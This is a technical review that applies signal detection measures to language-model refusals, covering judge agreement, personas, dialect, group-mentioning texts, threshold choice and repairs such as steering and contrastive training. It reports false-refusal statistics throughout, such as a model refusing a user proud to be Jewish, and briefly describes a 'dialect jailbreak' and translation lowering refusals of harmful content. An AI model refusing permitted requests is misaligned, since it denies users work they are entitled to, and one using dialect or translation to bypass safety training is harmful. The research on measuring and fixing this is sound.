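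Zhang and colleagues measured agreement among three AI judges using kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Kappa ranged from 0.66 in Javanese to 0.80 in Korean.

Garg and colleagues' Telugu results show that agreement between AI judges can be misleading. Their main judge, Gemma 4 31B, agreed with a second AI judge about as well in Telugu as in the other languages, with a kappa of 0.88. But when native speakers reviewed 320 of its labels in each Indian language, kappa was 0.56 in Telugu and at least 0.85 in the other four. In all 68 Telugu disagreements, the judge had labelled the answer a refusal and the reviewer thought the model had complied.

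These errors probably affect the hit rate most. The judge labelled about 11% of answers to harmless Telugu requests as refusals, which would be about 17 of the 160 such answers in the sample. Unless the sample was unusual, most of the 68 errors must therefore concern harmful requests. Correcting them would lower the Telugu hit rate, which would reduce d' and raise c. The size of the correction is uncertain because 46 of the 68 disagreements came from four requests, and the only reviewer could see the judge's labels.

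## Social groups: who is asking and who is mentioned

Some studies of social groups change who makes a request, for example by adding "I'm a Black man" before a question. Others change whom the request is about. Both changes differ from a good translation, which changes the words of a request but keeps its meaning.

When only the asker changes, the right answer usually stays the same. A question about killing a Python process is as harmless from a Muslim as from an atheist. One exception is a question about drinking games from a user who says they are twelve. If a model refuses more of both harmful and harmless requests from one group, it has a lower refusal threshold for that group.

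Requests that mention different groups also differ in other ways. A larger share of the requests that mention one group may be harmful, which changes the overall refusal rate even if H and F stay the same. The harmless requests that mention that group may also look more like harmful ones, which changes H and F even if the model treats every group alike.

Psychologists have measured such a bias in people. Joshua Correll and colleagues (2002) showed participants photographs of Black and white men who held either a gun or a harmless object, such as a phone, and gave them a fraction of a second to decide whether to shoot. Participants were more likely to shoot an unarmed man if he was Black, and to spare an armed man if he was white. Their ability to tell guns from other objects was about the same for both groups, but their threshold for shooting was lower for Black men. Correll and colleagues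 could separate the two because both groups included armed and unarmed men. None of the language model studies below has equivalent data.

### Personas

*No for Some, Yes for Others* (Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 personas on 16 open models from Meta, Google and Alibaba. It used three harmless tasks: deciding whether one sentence follows from another, rating a text's politeness, and judging whether a text is offensive. Each text appeared in ten versions, with randomly chosen personas and wordings.

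When given a persona, the models refused on average 14.68% of the offensiveness requests, 5.64% of the politeness requests and 1.37% of the logic requests. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues also ran the offensiveness task without personas and report the difference in refusal rate for five models, so those models' rates without personas can be calculated.

| Model | F, no persona | F, with persona | Rise in z(F) |
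|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 75.0% | 87.4% | 0.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 9.4% | 23.5% | 0.6 |
| Qwen1.5 32B | 0% | 17.3% | Not defined |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.03% | 13.2% | 2.3 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.02% | 3.8% | 1.8 |

The last column shows how far the threshold would have to fall to explain the rise on its own. The required fall is moderate for the two Llama models. For Gemma 2 9B, it is more than twice the largest shift that a blank image caused in any model, so something other than the threshold probably changed.

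One possible explanation is the task itself. The model has to predict whether, for example, a Black person would label a text as offensive, which means guessing the opinion of a whole group. The prompts do not identify the person asking. Refusing such a request is not obviously a mistake. Refusals also depended heavily on the wording. Gemma 2 9B refused 39.65% of the offensiveness requests when the prompt left the form of the answer open, and almost none when the prompt required only the label. With the same change, Qwen1.5 32B went from refusing 52% to almost none.

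Some of these refusals may be ordinary answers that were miscounted. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues identified refusals by matching phrases, and their list includes "no," at the start of an answer. Two of the three open-ended prompts ask whether a person of a certain group would give the text one label or the other, and an ordinary answer to that could start with "No".

Across models and tasks, refusal rates were highest for Black personas (14.67%) and white personas (12.34%), followed by transgender women, Muslims and transgender men at a little over 8%. Able-bodied people had the lowest rate (4.24%). Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues conclude that vulnerable groups are particularly affected, but white personas had the second-highest rate, so an explicit mention of race may matter as much as vulnerability does. Model and task each influenced refusals more than persona did.

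These data support neither a moved threshold nor poorer discrimination, because there were no harmful requests.

Other experiments show that giving a model a persona can increase or reduce refusals. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), which repeats classic psychology experiments with language models, reports far fewer refusals with either of two personas than with none. *Behavioral Coherence* (2025) reports the opposite problem, frequent refusals with some personas, in a survey about abortion where Llama 3.1 8B played different respondents. The model refused at least once for 75.0% of personas whose race was "Other", compared with 8.1% of white personas, and for 60.0% of those aged 15 to 18, compared with 6.6% of those aged 19 to 24. The racial difference is hard to justify, though a developer might defend the difference in age.

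A model's activations could help explain such effects. *User Persona Subspaces Modulate Refusal Behavior in Language Models* reports that models represent the user's persona in a few dimensions. Researchers could therefore check whether a persona changes a request's harmfulness score or only the decision to refuse.

### Stated identity and dialect

People rarely announce their race before asking a question, but their dialect may suggest it. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) compared these two signals. They asked two open models to respond in one sentence to each of 2,219 sentence openings from BOLD, a collection drawn from Wikipedia. One opening is "Criticism of anarchism mainly focuses on claims of".

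In three conditions, the user said he was a Black, white or Singaporean man and a sales executive. In two others, the user stated no identity but wrote the instruction in African American Vernacular English (AAVE) or Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore. The control was standard English with no stated identity. Qwen3-VL-8B never refused, so the figures below cover only Gemma 3 12B, which gave 2,201 answers in each condition.

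| Condition | Share counted as refusals | Explicit refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Stated: Black | 28.9% | 7 |
| Stated: white | 20.7% | 15 |
| Stated: Singaporean | 18.8% | 6 |
| AAVE | 5.4% | 3 |
| Singlish | 0.8% | 2 |
| Standard English, no identity | 4.5% | 5 |

Singlish was the only dialect that lowered the rate compared with the control, while AAVE raised it slightly. Haq and Saldías call the low rates for dialect a "dialect jailbreak", meaning that dialect gets past the model's safety training. For AAVE, the term fits only when the comparison is with stated identity.

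Most of the increase for stated identity comes from the biography as a whole, not the race in it. Adding the white man's biography to the control raised z(F) by 0.88, and changing "white" to "Black" raised it by another 0.26. The second increase is clearer evidence of unequal treatment because only one word changed.

The last column is a bigger problem for any claim about safety, because only 38 of the 1,743 answers counted as refusals declined the request outright. The other 97.8% were deflections, such as asking for the full prompt or saying that the model didn't understand. The white user was explicitly refused most often, but only 15 times in 2,201 requests.

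Haq and Saldías count deflections because a deflected user goes without help, just as a refused one does. They also found 706 openings that Gemma completed in some conditions but not in others, so the openings can't be the whole cause. This is good evidence that stating an identity worsens the service, but not that it lowers the refusal threshold, since asking a user to finish a sentence has no clear connection to harm. The study also can't show a change in discrimination ability, because it has no harmful requests and hardly any real refusals.

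### Equal treatment with unequal refusal rates

Overall refusal rates become misleading when the group mentioned in the text changes. For example, a model with a hit rate of 90% and a false-refusal rate of 10% has a d' of 2.56 and a c of 0. Suppose these values are the same for texts about two groups, and the model receives equal numbers of texts about each. If 30% of the texts about group A are harmful and 60% of those about group B are, the model will refuse 34% of the texts about group A and 58% of those about group B.

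| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful texts refused, as a share of all texts | 27% | 54% |
| Harmless texts refused, as a share of all texts | 7% | 4% |
| Overall refusal rate | 34% | 58% |
| Refusal rate if 45% of texts were harmful | 46% | 46% |
| Overall rate minus adjusted rate | −12 points | +12 points |

The model treats the groups identically, and the whole gap in overall refusal rates comes from the mix of texts. Those rates make the model seem much more protective of group B, or much more likely to censor discussion of it.

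The last two rows show the composition adjustment that *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) uses in an audit of 21 open models. The adjusted rate is the average of the group's refusal rates on harmful and harmless texts, weighted by the proportions of those texts in the whole test, here 45% and 55%. The adjustment subtracts this rate from the group's overall refusal rate.

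Writing q for the share of harmful texts in the whole test and q_g for the share in group g, the difference simplifies to

Δ = (q_g − q) × (H_g − F_g)

For group B, that is (0.60 − 0.45) × (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.12, or 12 points. The difference is zero whenever a group has the average share of harmful texts, however badly the model treats that group. It therefore measures the effect of the mix of texts. In one table caption, Al Hasan and Biswas nevertheless interpret positive values as over-protection, which would be wrong for group B.

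### An audit of 21 open models

The audit covers OR-Bench, XSTest, BOLD and ToxiGen. Only ToxiGen can be used to compare harmful and harmless texts by group. It has about 251,000 machine-generated texts on 13 groups, and half of the texts are toxic. A judge model, Llama 3.3 70B, labelled each answer as a refusal, a safe answer or an unsafe answer.

The composition effect is small, about two percentage points at most, because toxic and harmless texts are nearly balanced in each group. Oddly, its sign differs between models for texts about physically disabled people, at +1.16 points in Llama 3 8B and −0.12 in Gemma 2 9B. Every model received the same texts, so q_g − q is the same for all of them. If the published values follow the formula, H_g − F_g must be positive in one model and negative in the other, which means that one of them refused harmless texts about disabled people more often than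 toxic ones.

That doesn't necessarily mean the model mistook one for the other. A model can respond to a hateful statement by correcting it, which the judge labels a safe answer, not a refusal. For the same reason, the share of toxic texts that got no unsafe answer is not a hit rate, and the published figures are not enough to calculate d' for each group.

Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that models over-protect prominent racial and religious groups and protect disabled people less well. The first claim has some support. Llama 3.1 8B refused 8.6% of all harmless ToxiGen texts, but 16.3% of those about Jewish people and 11.5% of those about Latinos. In one case, Llama 3 8B refused to respond to a user who wrote that they were proud to be Jewish.

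The finding about disability depends mostly on one model. Airavata, a small model built for India, gave unsafe answers to 9.0% of toxic texts about people with mental disabilities, compared with 2.6% to 5.7% for the other groups. No other model has a clear gap of this kind. In DeepSeek-R1-7B, the rate for mental disability was the lowest of all 13 groups (0.05%), and the rate for Jewish people was the highest (0.59%).

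Most models' unsafe-answer rates are also too low to compare groups with confidence. For Llama 3.1 8B, they range from 0.04% for Muslims to 0.20% for women. A second judge model put the overall rate at 1.12%, about ten times the first judge's 0.11%. Across all models and tests, the two judges agreed closely on false refusals (a correlation of 0.99) but poorly on unsafe answers (0.36).

Llama 3.1 8B's false-refusal rate for Jewish people was nearly twice the average, but its rate of unsafe answers was also above average, at 0.19% compared with 0.11%. A lower refusal threshold should reduce unsafe answers, so more errors of both kinds would suggest poorer discrimination or harder texts, which the term "over-protection" can conceal. The evidence is thin, since 0.19% of the toxic texts about Jewish people is fewer than 20 answers. The published data do not establish a moved threshold or poorer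 discrimination for any group.

The audit is more informative about differences between models. On OR-Bench, false refusals and unsafe answers were almost uncorrelated (−0.03), and Al Hasan and Biswas infer that the two failures are independent. If models differed only in threshold, the correlation would be clearly negative, because those that refused more harmless requests would give fewer unsafe answers. Airavata had by far the most false refusals (40.7%) but also many unsafe answers (11.7%), which hides much of that pattern. Without it, the correlation calculated from the published rates is about −0.4. Differences in threshold therefore probably explain part of the variation between models, and Airavata's poor discrimination is a separate problem.

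### Requests to remove hate from a text

Some harmless requests contain hateful text because the user wants to make it less hateful. In *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models*, Im, Yuan and Färber (2026) asked nine models to detoxify tens of thousands of hateful or offensive English texts while keeping their meaning. Depending on the model and the dataset, 3% to 32% of the answers were false refusals, including answers that did the task but added a moral lecture.

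To compare groups, Im and colleagues divided each group's share of the false refusals by its share of all the texts. This ratio equals the group's false-refusal rate divided by the overall rate.

| Subject of the text | Ratio to the average false-refusal rate |
|---|---|
| Nationality | 1.63 |
| Religion | 1.49 |
| Political ideology | 1.36 |
| Ability | 0.99 |
| Gender and sex | 0.81 |

If the average false-refusal rate is 12%, these ratios give 19.6% for texts about nationality and 9.7% for texts about gender and sex. A threshold difference of about 0.4 would be enough to produce that gap.

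However, the texts that models refused were generally more toxic than the rest, and Im and colleagues did not compare groups at the same level of toxicity. If insults about nationality tend to be more extreme, a model that applied the same threshold to every group would refuse more of them. Swearing seems to matter less, since only about 20% of the refused texts in one dataset and 50% to 60% in the other two contained swear words.

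The study therefore shows unequal false refusals across groups but not their cause. Every request was harmless, so the study could not measure a hit rate (the share of harmful requests refused), and the difference may come from the texts rather than from how the model treats each group.

Im and colleagues also tried translating the texts into Chinese, having GPT-4o mini detoxify them and translating the results back. On one dataset, this reduced false refusals from 11.8% to 1.1%. If the threshold alone explains the drop, it rose by about 1.1 standard deviations, enough to reduce a hit rate of 90% to 57%. Im and colleagues suspect that models are less sensitive to harm in Chinese. That reduced sensitivity could be acceptable in a service that only detoxifies text, but not in a general chatbot.

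### Unfinished sentences in English and Swahili

A third way to vary the group is to insert its name into fixed sentences, which removes most differences in wording. In *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Njuguna and Feng (2026) inserted the names of different groups into 50 unfinished sentences, such as "A [group] is known for...", to make 4,900 English prompts, which they machine-translated into Swahili. GPT-5.2 refused 169 of the English prompts and none of the Swahili ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash refused none in either language.

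Race and ethnicity accounted for 104 of the 169 refusals. The paper gives refusal rates of 17.8% for "Black person", 11.8% for "Asian person" and 8.9% for "Jewish person", but these are probably shares of all refusals. With 50 sentences per group, any refusal rate would be a multiple of 2%, whereas 30, 20 and 15 out of 169 round to the three figures given. If so, GPT-5.2 refused 60% of the sentences about a Black person, 40% of those about an Asian person and 30% of those about a Jewish person, a much larger disparity than the paper reports.

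Zhang and colleagues count all these refusals as false refusals because the sentences are neutral. But completing "A Black person tends to..." can easily lead to a stereotype, and their judge found stereotypes in 43.4% of GPT-5.2's English answers. Some testers would prefer a refusal. If refusing is right, the English refusals count as hits and the Swahili answers count as misses.

The refusals also affect the study's comparison of stereotyping in English and Swahili. Stereotypes appeared in 39.2% of GPT-5.2's English answers about race and ethnicity and 51.2% of its Swahili answers. The published statistics imply about 600 such prompts in each language. If the judge counted refusals as free of stereotypes, excluding the 104 English refusals raises the English figure to about 47%. Most of the apparent increase in Swahili would then come from the absence of those refusals.

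A higher threshold in Swahili could explain the absence of refusals, as it could for some of the models that refuse fewer harmful requests outside English. The threshold would have to be about 1.9 higher, which would cut a 90% hit rate to 27%. A general shift that large seems unlikely, because the eight models that Akinode and colleagues tested, including GPT-5.2, on average refused harmless requests almost as often in Swahili as in English. Zhang and colleagues suggest that particular English words trigger the refusals, which fits the results better. But they tested no clearly harmful prompts, so their data don't support either a shifted threshold or poorer discrimination.

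### What equal treatment requires

Hardt, Price and Srebro proposed a standard called equalized odds in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016). Applied to refusals, it requires the same hit rate and the same false-refusal rate for every group. It permits different overall refusal rates, so the model in the example with groups A and B passes.

Under the equal-variance model, equalized odds holds only if both discrimination and the threshold match across groups. Suppose a model has a d' of 2.56 for one group, with a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, and a d' of 1.56 for another. Even with a separate threshold for the second group, the developer cannot make both of its rates match the first group's.

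| Threshold for the second group | H | F |
|---|---|---|
| Set to match the first group's hit rate | 90% | 39% |
| Set to match the first group's false-refusal rate | 61% | 10% |

The second group gets either about four times as many false refusals or much weaker protection. To give both groups equal rates, the developer must improve the model's discrimination ability for the second group or reduce it for the first.

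A test of equalized odds also needs comparable requests. Swapping one group's name for another in matched harmful and harmless sentences would remove many of the differences in ToxiGen and the detoxification data. Some would remain because, as Al Hasan and Biswas point out, the same phrase can harm one group more than another. For some sentences, the right answer depends on the group, and people have to decide which ones before calculating H and F.

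## Which repairs move the threshold and which improve discrimination

Before moving a refusal threshold, a developer has to decide where it should be. The best place is not necessarily c = 0, and it can differ between languages even if the developer's priorities are the same in all of them.

### Where the threshold should be

Suppose a request has apparent harm x. Refusing it costs less on average than answering it when

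P(harmful | x) × cost of a harmful answer > P(harmless | x) × cost of a false refusal

By Bayes' rule, the odds that the request is harmful are the overall odds, P(harmful)/P(harmless), multiplied by the likelihood ratio. This ratio is how many times more common that level of apparent harm is among harmful requests than among harmless ones. The model should therefore refuse when the likelihood ratio exceeds

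β = [P(harmless)/P(harmful)] × [cost of a false refusal/cost of a harmful answer]

Under the equal-variance model, the likelihood ratio at x is e^(d'x). Setting it equal to β at the threshold gives

c = ln β / d'

*Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory* gives a more general version, in which correct decisions also have payoffs. *Optimal metacognitive decision strategies in signal detection theory* (Maniscalco, Charles and Peters, 2024) warns that a threshold is optimal only for a stated goal, which here is the lowest average loss.

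Suppose 1 request in 100 is harmful and a harmful answer is ten times as bad as a false refusal. Then β is 99/10 = 9.9. The table shows the rule applied to English (d' = 2.56) and language C (d' = 1.17) from the opening example. Losses are per 1,000 requests, with a false refusal counted as 1.

| | c | H | F | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, best threshold | 0.90 | 65% | 1.5% | 50 |
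| C, best threshold | 1.96 | 8% | 0.5% | 97 |
| C, English threshold | 0.90 | 38% | 7% | 131 |
| Either language, no refusals | – | 0% | 0% | 100 |

Giving C the same threshold as English would be worse than never refusing in C. Even the best threshold for C is hardly better than never refusing, because the model separates harmful from harmless requests so poorly in C that it makes too many false refusals for each harmful request it catches.

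If a harmful answer is a thousand times as bad as a false refusal, the best thresholds are −0.90 in English and −1.98 in C. The model would then refuse 35% of harmless requests in English and 92% in C. Poorer discrimination moves the best threshold further towards whichever response is safer by default, so languages that differ in d' should have different thresholds.

However, the rule is the same in every language when it is expressed as a probability. With the original weights for each type of error, the model should refuse when the chance that a request is harmful exceeds 1/11, or about 9%. A developer could use one cut-off for all languages if the model's probabilities were equally accurate in each.

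The inputs have to describe the requests that people actually send. Most of those are far easier than the prompts in XSTest, so using a d' measured on a difficult test would put the threshold in the wrong place.

### Moving a threshold in FlipAct

The most detailed evidence on how to move a threshold comes from FlipAct, Dong and colleagues' test of whether models know when to use a tool. In FlipAct the signal is that the tool would help, so a high threshold means reluctance to act. For refusals, the equivalent is a low c, because a model that over-refuses is also too reluctant to do what the user asks.

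FlipAct calculates a tool's benefit, ΔU, from two numbers. The state is a whole number v, with 0 as normal, and the tool changes it by t:

ΔU = |v| − |v + t|

A very dry room is at −2. A humidifier adds 2, which brings the room to 0, so ΔU = 2 − 0 = 2. An industrial dehumidifier subtracts 3, which takes the room to −5, so ΔU = 2 − 5 = −3. The right answer is "yes" if ΔU is above zero. Language models labelled what each tool does, and the formula then produced the answers to all 1,880 questions.

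For each of 44 open models, Dong and colleagues fitted the share of "yes" answers to

P(yes) = σ(a × (ΔU − τ))

where σ is the logistic function. The slope a measures discrimination, and τ is the score at which the model says "yes" half the time. The curve fits only roughly, because most models say "yes" about as often to a small benefit as to a large one. Dong and colleagues therefore rely on the sign and ranking of τ more than its exact value.

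Eighteen of the 21 models with a well-measured τ were too reluctant to act. Discrimination generally rose with size within a model family, but size did not determine the threshold. Two releases of Mistral Small, both with 24 billion parameters, had τ values of +2.18 and −1.10.

Dong and colleagues first tried steering. They found a direction in each model's activations that predicted its own "yes" answers, then added it while the model decided whether to call a tool in another benchmark, When2Call. In Mistral Small, tool calls rose from 37% to 55% and the criterion c fell from 0.39 to −0.13. Accuracy changed by at most four points in any of the five models.

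Only steering strengths that kept d' within 25% of its original value were considered, so d' stayed stable partly because of that choice. On two of four further benchmarks, no steering strength kept Mistral Small's d' within that range.

They then made the change permanent by training four models to imitate their own steered copies. For comparison, they trained the same models on the correct answers. Each cell below gives three values on new questions, in this order: before training, after imitation, and after training on correct answers.

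| Model | Discrimination (a) | Threshold (τ) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.47 / 0.55 / 1.09 | 2.33 / −2.11 / −0.02 | 60% / 64% / 78% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.75 / 0.73 / 1.22 | 1.88 / 0.86 / 0.18 | 65% / 70% / 83% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.36 / 0.35 / 1.56 | 2.17 / 0.30 / −0.41 | 59% / 61% / 83% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.59 / 0.42 / 1.16 | 3.47 / 0.19 / 0.08 | 59% / 62% / 79% |

Imitation lowered every threshold without a statistically significant change in discrimination (a). For Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma, the data rule out a change in a of more than 0.12. They don't rule out a larger change for the other two models, and Mistral's fall from 0.59 to 0.42 could be real. Training on correct answers raised discrimination in all four models and also moved their thresholds close to zero. This training improved accuracy by 17 to 24 points, compared with one to five for imitation.

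Imitation also moved the threshold towards action on six other benchmarks, in all 23 combinations of model and benchmark that could be scored. The improvement in discrimination did not carry over to these benchmarks, since d' rose on some and fell on others, much as it did after training on shuffled answers.

The effect of lowering the threshold depended on where the model started. In the 10 combinations that began too reluctant, balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two kinds of question) rose by one to six points. In the 13 that began too ready to act, it fell in 12 and rose in the other by one point, which was within the margin of error.

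A developer can avoid most of these losses with a few labelled examples. Steering five models towards action on five benchmarks lowered balanced accuracy in 12 of the 25 combinations. When Dong and colleagues used fifty examples to choose the direction and strength of steering, balanced accuracy fell in only one. A simpler method, adding a constant to the model's preference for one answer word, did not lower balanced accuracy in any of the 20 combinations where it was possible.

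One result also confirms the earlier warning about unequal variance. On QuestBench, where a model must say whether it has enough information to solve a problem, imitation lowered Qwen3-8B's c by 1.99 and raised its d' by 0.72, but its AUC, calculated from the model's answer probabilities, fell by 0.01. With a slope of 1.42, a threshold shift as large as the one in c would raise d' by 0.69 even if discrimination stayed the same.

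### From tool use to refusals

Steering and imitation may work less well on refusals than on tool use. Most of the shift from imitation was a stronger preference for the word "yes", which reversed when Dong and colleagues reversed the question. On the four other benchmarks with yes-or-no answers, c fell by 0.13 to 1.97. On the two benchmarks without yes-or-no answers, it fell by only 0.04 to 0.21. Refusals are more like these two because the model writes a free-form answer.

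The steering direction also differs from the refusal direction. Removing the refusal direction and two others from it left more than two thirds of its effect in three of the models. How readily a model uses a tool therefore seems largely separate from how readily it answers a suspicious request.

In *OPIUM*, Aravindan, Rastogi and colleagues (2026) directly tested how steering affects refusals by adding a refusal vector, a direction that makes refusals more likely, to the activations of two models. They used 320 harmful requests from HarmBench and 318 harmless ones from FalseReject, a benchmark of requests that models tend to refuse by mistake. They also tested a modified vector, OPIUM, optimised to keep the increase in refusals of harmful requests without the increase for harmless ones. The values of d' and c below are calculated from their published rates, counting only direct refusals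 of harmless requests.

| Model | Steering | H | F | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 67.5% | 4.7% | 2.1 | 0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Refusal vector | 85.9% | 11.6% | 2.3 | 0.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | OPIUM | 72.5% | 5.7% | 2.2 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 74.7% | 43.4% | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Refusal vector | 84.7% | 48.1% | 1.1 | −0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | OPIUM | 79.7% | 45.9% | 0.9 | −0.4 |

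In Qwen, the refusal vector mainly moved the threshold, and the small rise in d' is within sampling error. In Llama, c and d' each changed by about 0.24, so the vector may also have improved discrimination, though with so few requests much of the rise in d' could be due to chance.

Aravindan and colleagues conclude that OPIUM improves the trade-off between safety and usefulness. But by these figures, OPIUM mostly undoes the threshold shift, which weaker steering might also do. OPIUM looks better if partial answers to harmless requests also count as refusals. Qwen's d' is then 0.6 without steering, 0.8 with the refusal vector and 0.9 with OPIUM.

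A more direct method is to build an adjustable threshold into the model. Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal Tokens*, trained Llama 3 8B to begin every refusal with a special marker and every other answer with a different one. The model assigns the refusal marker a probability before it writes anything, and the developer chooses how high that probability must be for the model to refuse. Changing this threshold moved the true and false refusal rates together, without retraining. These pairs of rates trace a measured ROC curve, but the curve isn't specific to harm because the test covered several reasons for refusing, such as incomplete questions.

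System prompts are easier to change. Gupta and Tanwisuth found that these prompts also mostly move the threshold, but a prompt can't set it as precisely.

### Training a model to separate similar requests

Better discrimination usually requires changing what the model learns. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Discern Truth from Falsehood* that over-refusal spreads during safety training because each step that teaches a model to refuse a harmful request also makes it more likely to refuse requests it processes similarly. They estimated this spillover from the model's gradients, which show how a training step changes its answers, and found it was large between harmful requests and harmless ones that sound harmful.

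Contrastive refinement adds a short stage before ordinary safety training. The model receives 250 harmless requests from XSTest and 500 harmful ones from another dataset. Training pushes the two groups' activations apart at a middle layer and pulls activations within each group together, while the later layers stay fixed. The added stage took less than a minute on the three models tested. Safety training then uses 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmful requests paired with safe answers.

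Lu and colleagues claim that the method reduces over-refusal while preserving safety. The table tests this claim using their results on 1,319 hard harmless requests from OR-Bench and 938 harmful requests from five other sources. For the harmful requests, H is the share of answers that a judge model classified as safe. It only approximates the hit rate, because a safe answer may not be a refusal.

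| Model | Training | H | F | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Ordinary | 72% | 28% | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | With refinement | 81% | 17% | 1.8 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Ordinary | 95% | 66% | 1.2 | −1.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | With refinement | 94% | 29% | 2.1 | −0.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | Ordinary | 93% | 41% | 1.7 | −0.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | With refinement | 91% | 15% | 2.4 | −0.2 |

These results support the claim. Discrimination improved by 0.7 to 0.9, and the threshold also rose in the two larger models. Qwen2.5-7B's hit rate stayed at 94% when its false-refusal rate fell to 29%, whereas a higher threshold alone would have lowered the hit rate to 75%. Unequal variance can't explain this either, because the slope would have to be about 0.1.

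The gain is less consistent on other harmless requests. On the three other benchmarks not used in training, d' rose in all nine combinations of model and benchmark, but Llama's rise was only 0.04 on one benchmark and 0.11 on another, compared with 0.7 on OR-Bench. XSTest is a poor test here because its harmless requests were part of the training.

The labelling method is unlikely to explain the drop in false refusals. The rates above come from phrase matching, but under GPT-5.1's labels the smallest model's false-refusal rate on OR-Bench still fell, from 35% to 20%. The main results put that model's compliance on OR-Bench at 83%, while two later tables give 93% for what seems to be the same version. This section uses the lower figure, which gives the more cautious estimate.

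A bigger doubt is whether the models learned to recognise harm. The harmful and harmless requests came from different sources in both training and testing, so the models could have told them apart partly by style. Testing the models on harmful and harmless requests that are matched by topic and absent from training would settle this.

Two older steering methods did nearly as well in some cases. On OR-Bench, SCANS raised Llama's d' to 2.3, and Surgical raised Qwen2.5-7B's to 2.0. Both methods affect different requests differently. SCANS uses a classifier to decide how to steer each request, like the calibrated classifier that Aziz and colleagues used for low-resource languages. Surgical also removes a direction linked to false refusals. Steering can therefore improve discrimination if it treats harmful and harmless requests differently. However, Surgical made Qwen2.5-7B's answers noticeably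 worse.

Better examples in ordinary training can also improve discrimination. Adding XSTest's harmless requests to the training data raised Qwen2.5-7B's d' from 1.2 to 1.7. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) takes harmful training requests, extracts the cues that trigger refusals, and generates harmless requests that contain the same cues. The model then has to learn what distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, since the cue alone no longer predicts a refusal.

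### The price of separate thresholds

A developer could try to avoid retraining by giving each language its own threshold, but this involves a trade-off. Two studies show a similar trade-off in models that choose from a fixed list of options, though they measure confidence in an answer rather than refusals of harmful requests. In that setting, the application accepts an answer if the model's confidence exceeds a threshold and otherwise passes the request to a person.

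Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage*, sent 1,000 voice-assistant requests in 51 languages to three such models. At a confidence threshold of 0.9, OpenAI's gpt-6-luna automatically handled 59% of the English requests, 36% of the Swahili and 27% of the Javanese. In one example, it correctly recognised a question about the time in all three languages, but its confidence was 0.98 in English, 0.52 in Swahili and 0.30 in Javanese.

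Lowering the Javanese threshold would let gpt-6-luna accept more answers, but 8.1% of the Javanese answers it accepted at 0.9 were already wrong, compared with 5.1% in English. When Yao and colleagues set a separate threshold for each language to keep errors at about 5%, the model handled only 9.8% of the Javanese requests, compared with 58% in English and an average of 41% in the other languages.

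Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, found the same problem in 25 open models and 14 languages. They chose a threshold for each model at which 95% of accepted English answers were correct. In Tamil, only 90% of answers accepted at that threshold were correct, because confidence had fallen less than accuracy. Restoring the 95% rate in each language meant accepting fewer answers, 73% overall and 60% in Tamil, compared with 85% in English.

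The thresholds could not fix this because confidence also separated right answers from wrong ones less well outside English. In Tamil, the AUC fell from 0.895 to 0.853. A separate threshold can correct confidence that is uniformly too high or too low, but it can't restore the lost separation. It also needs labelled data in each language. Accuracy on new accepted answers was 93.7% with 50 examples and 94.9% with 500.

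Changing the input or the model can do more than moving the threshold. When Yao and colleagues translated requests into English first, the average gap between English and other languages at the 0.9 threshold shrank to about one percentage point, counting only requests that the model got right in both. At a common 5% error rate, English still did better. Du and colleagues found that the loss of accuracy in Tamil depended heavily on the base model. All eight models built on Qwen3.8 lost 14 to 18 points, while the other 17 lost 3 to 6.

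### Choosing a repair

These results suggest an order for diagnosing a model that refuses too much or too little.

1. Measure both refusal rates on matched harmful and harmless requests, using the same requests before and after any change. Label deflections separately, and separate the model's refusals from those of any filter.
2. Calculate d' and c for each condition. If H and F both rise or both fall, the threshold has probably moved. If they move in opposite directions, discrimination has changed. A third operating point helps to rule out unequal variance.
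3. If the model's activations are available, check how well a classifier can use them to separate harmful from harmless requests that look alike. Good separation with a low d' suggests that the model detects the harm but doesn't act on it.
4. If discrimination is good enough, calculate the best c from the costs and the share of harmful requests, and move the threshold with a system prompt, steering or a refusal marker.
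5. If discrimination is poor but the activations separate the requests well, try steering that depends on a classifier. If they don't, try training on matched examples, translating the input or using a different base model.
6. Set the threshold again after any change in discrimination, because the best c depends on d' and training on correct answers can move the threshold too. Then repeat the test with requests from a new source.

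The second step needs more data than most refusal tests have. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), which steers a model that assesses damaged buildings, calls a change a pure threshold shift if c moves by more than 0.10 and d' by no more than 0.10. At a hit rate of 90% and a false-refusal rate of 10%, measuring a single d' to within 0.10 takes about 2,300 harmful and 2,300 harmless requests. With XSTest's 200 harmful and 250 harmless requests, the margin of error is about 0.3. A test of that size can detect a collapse like Qwen's in Amharic, but not a change of 0.1 or 0.2 in d'.
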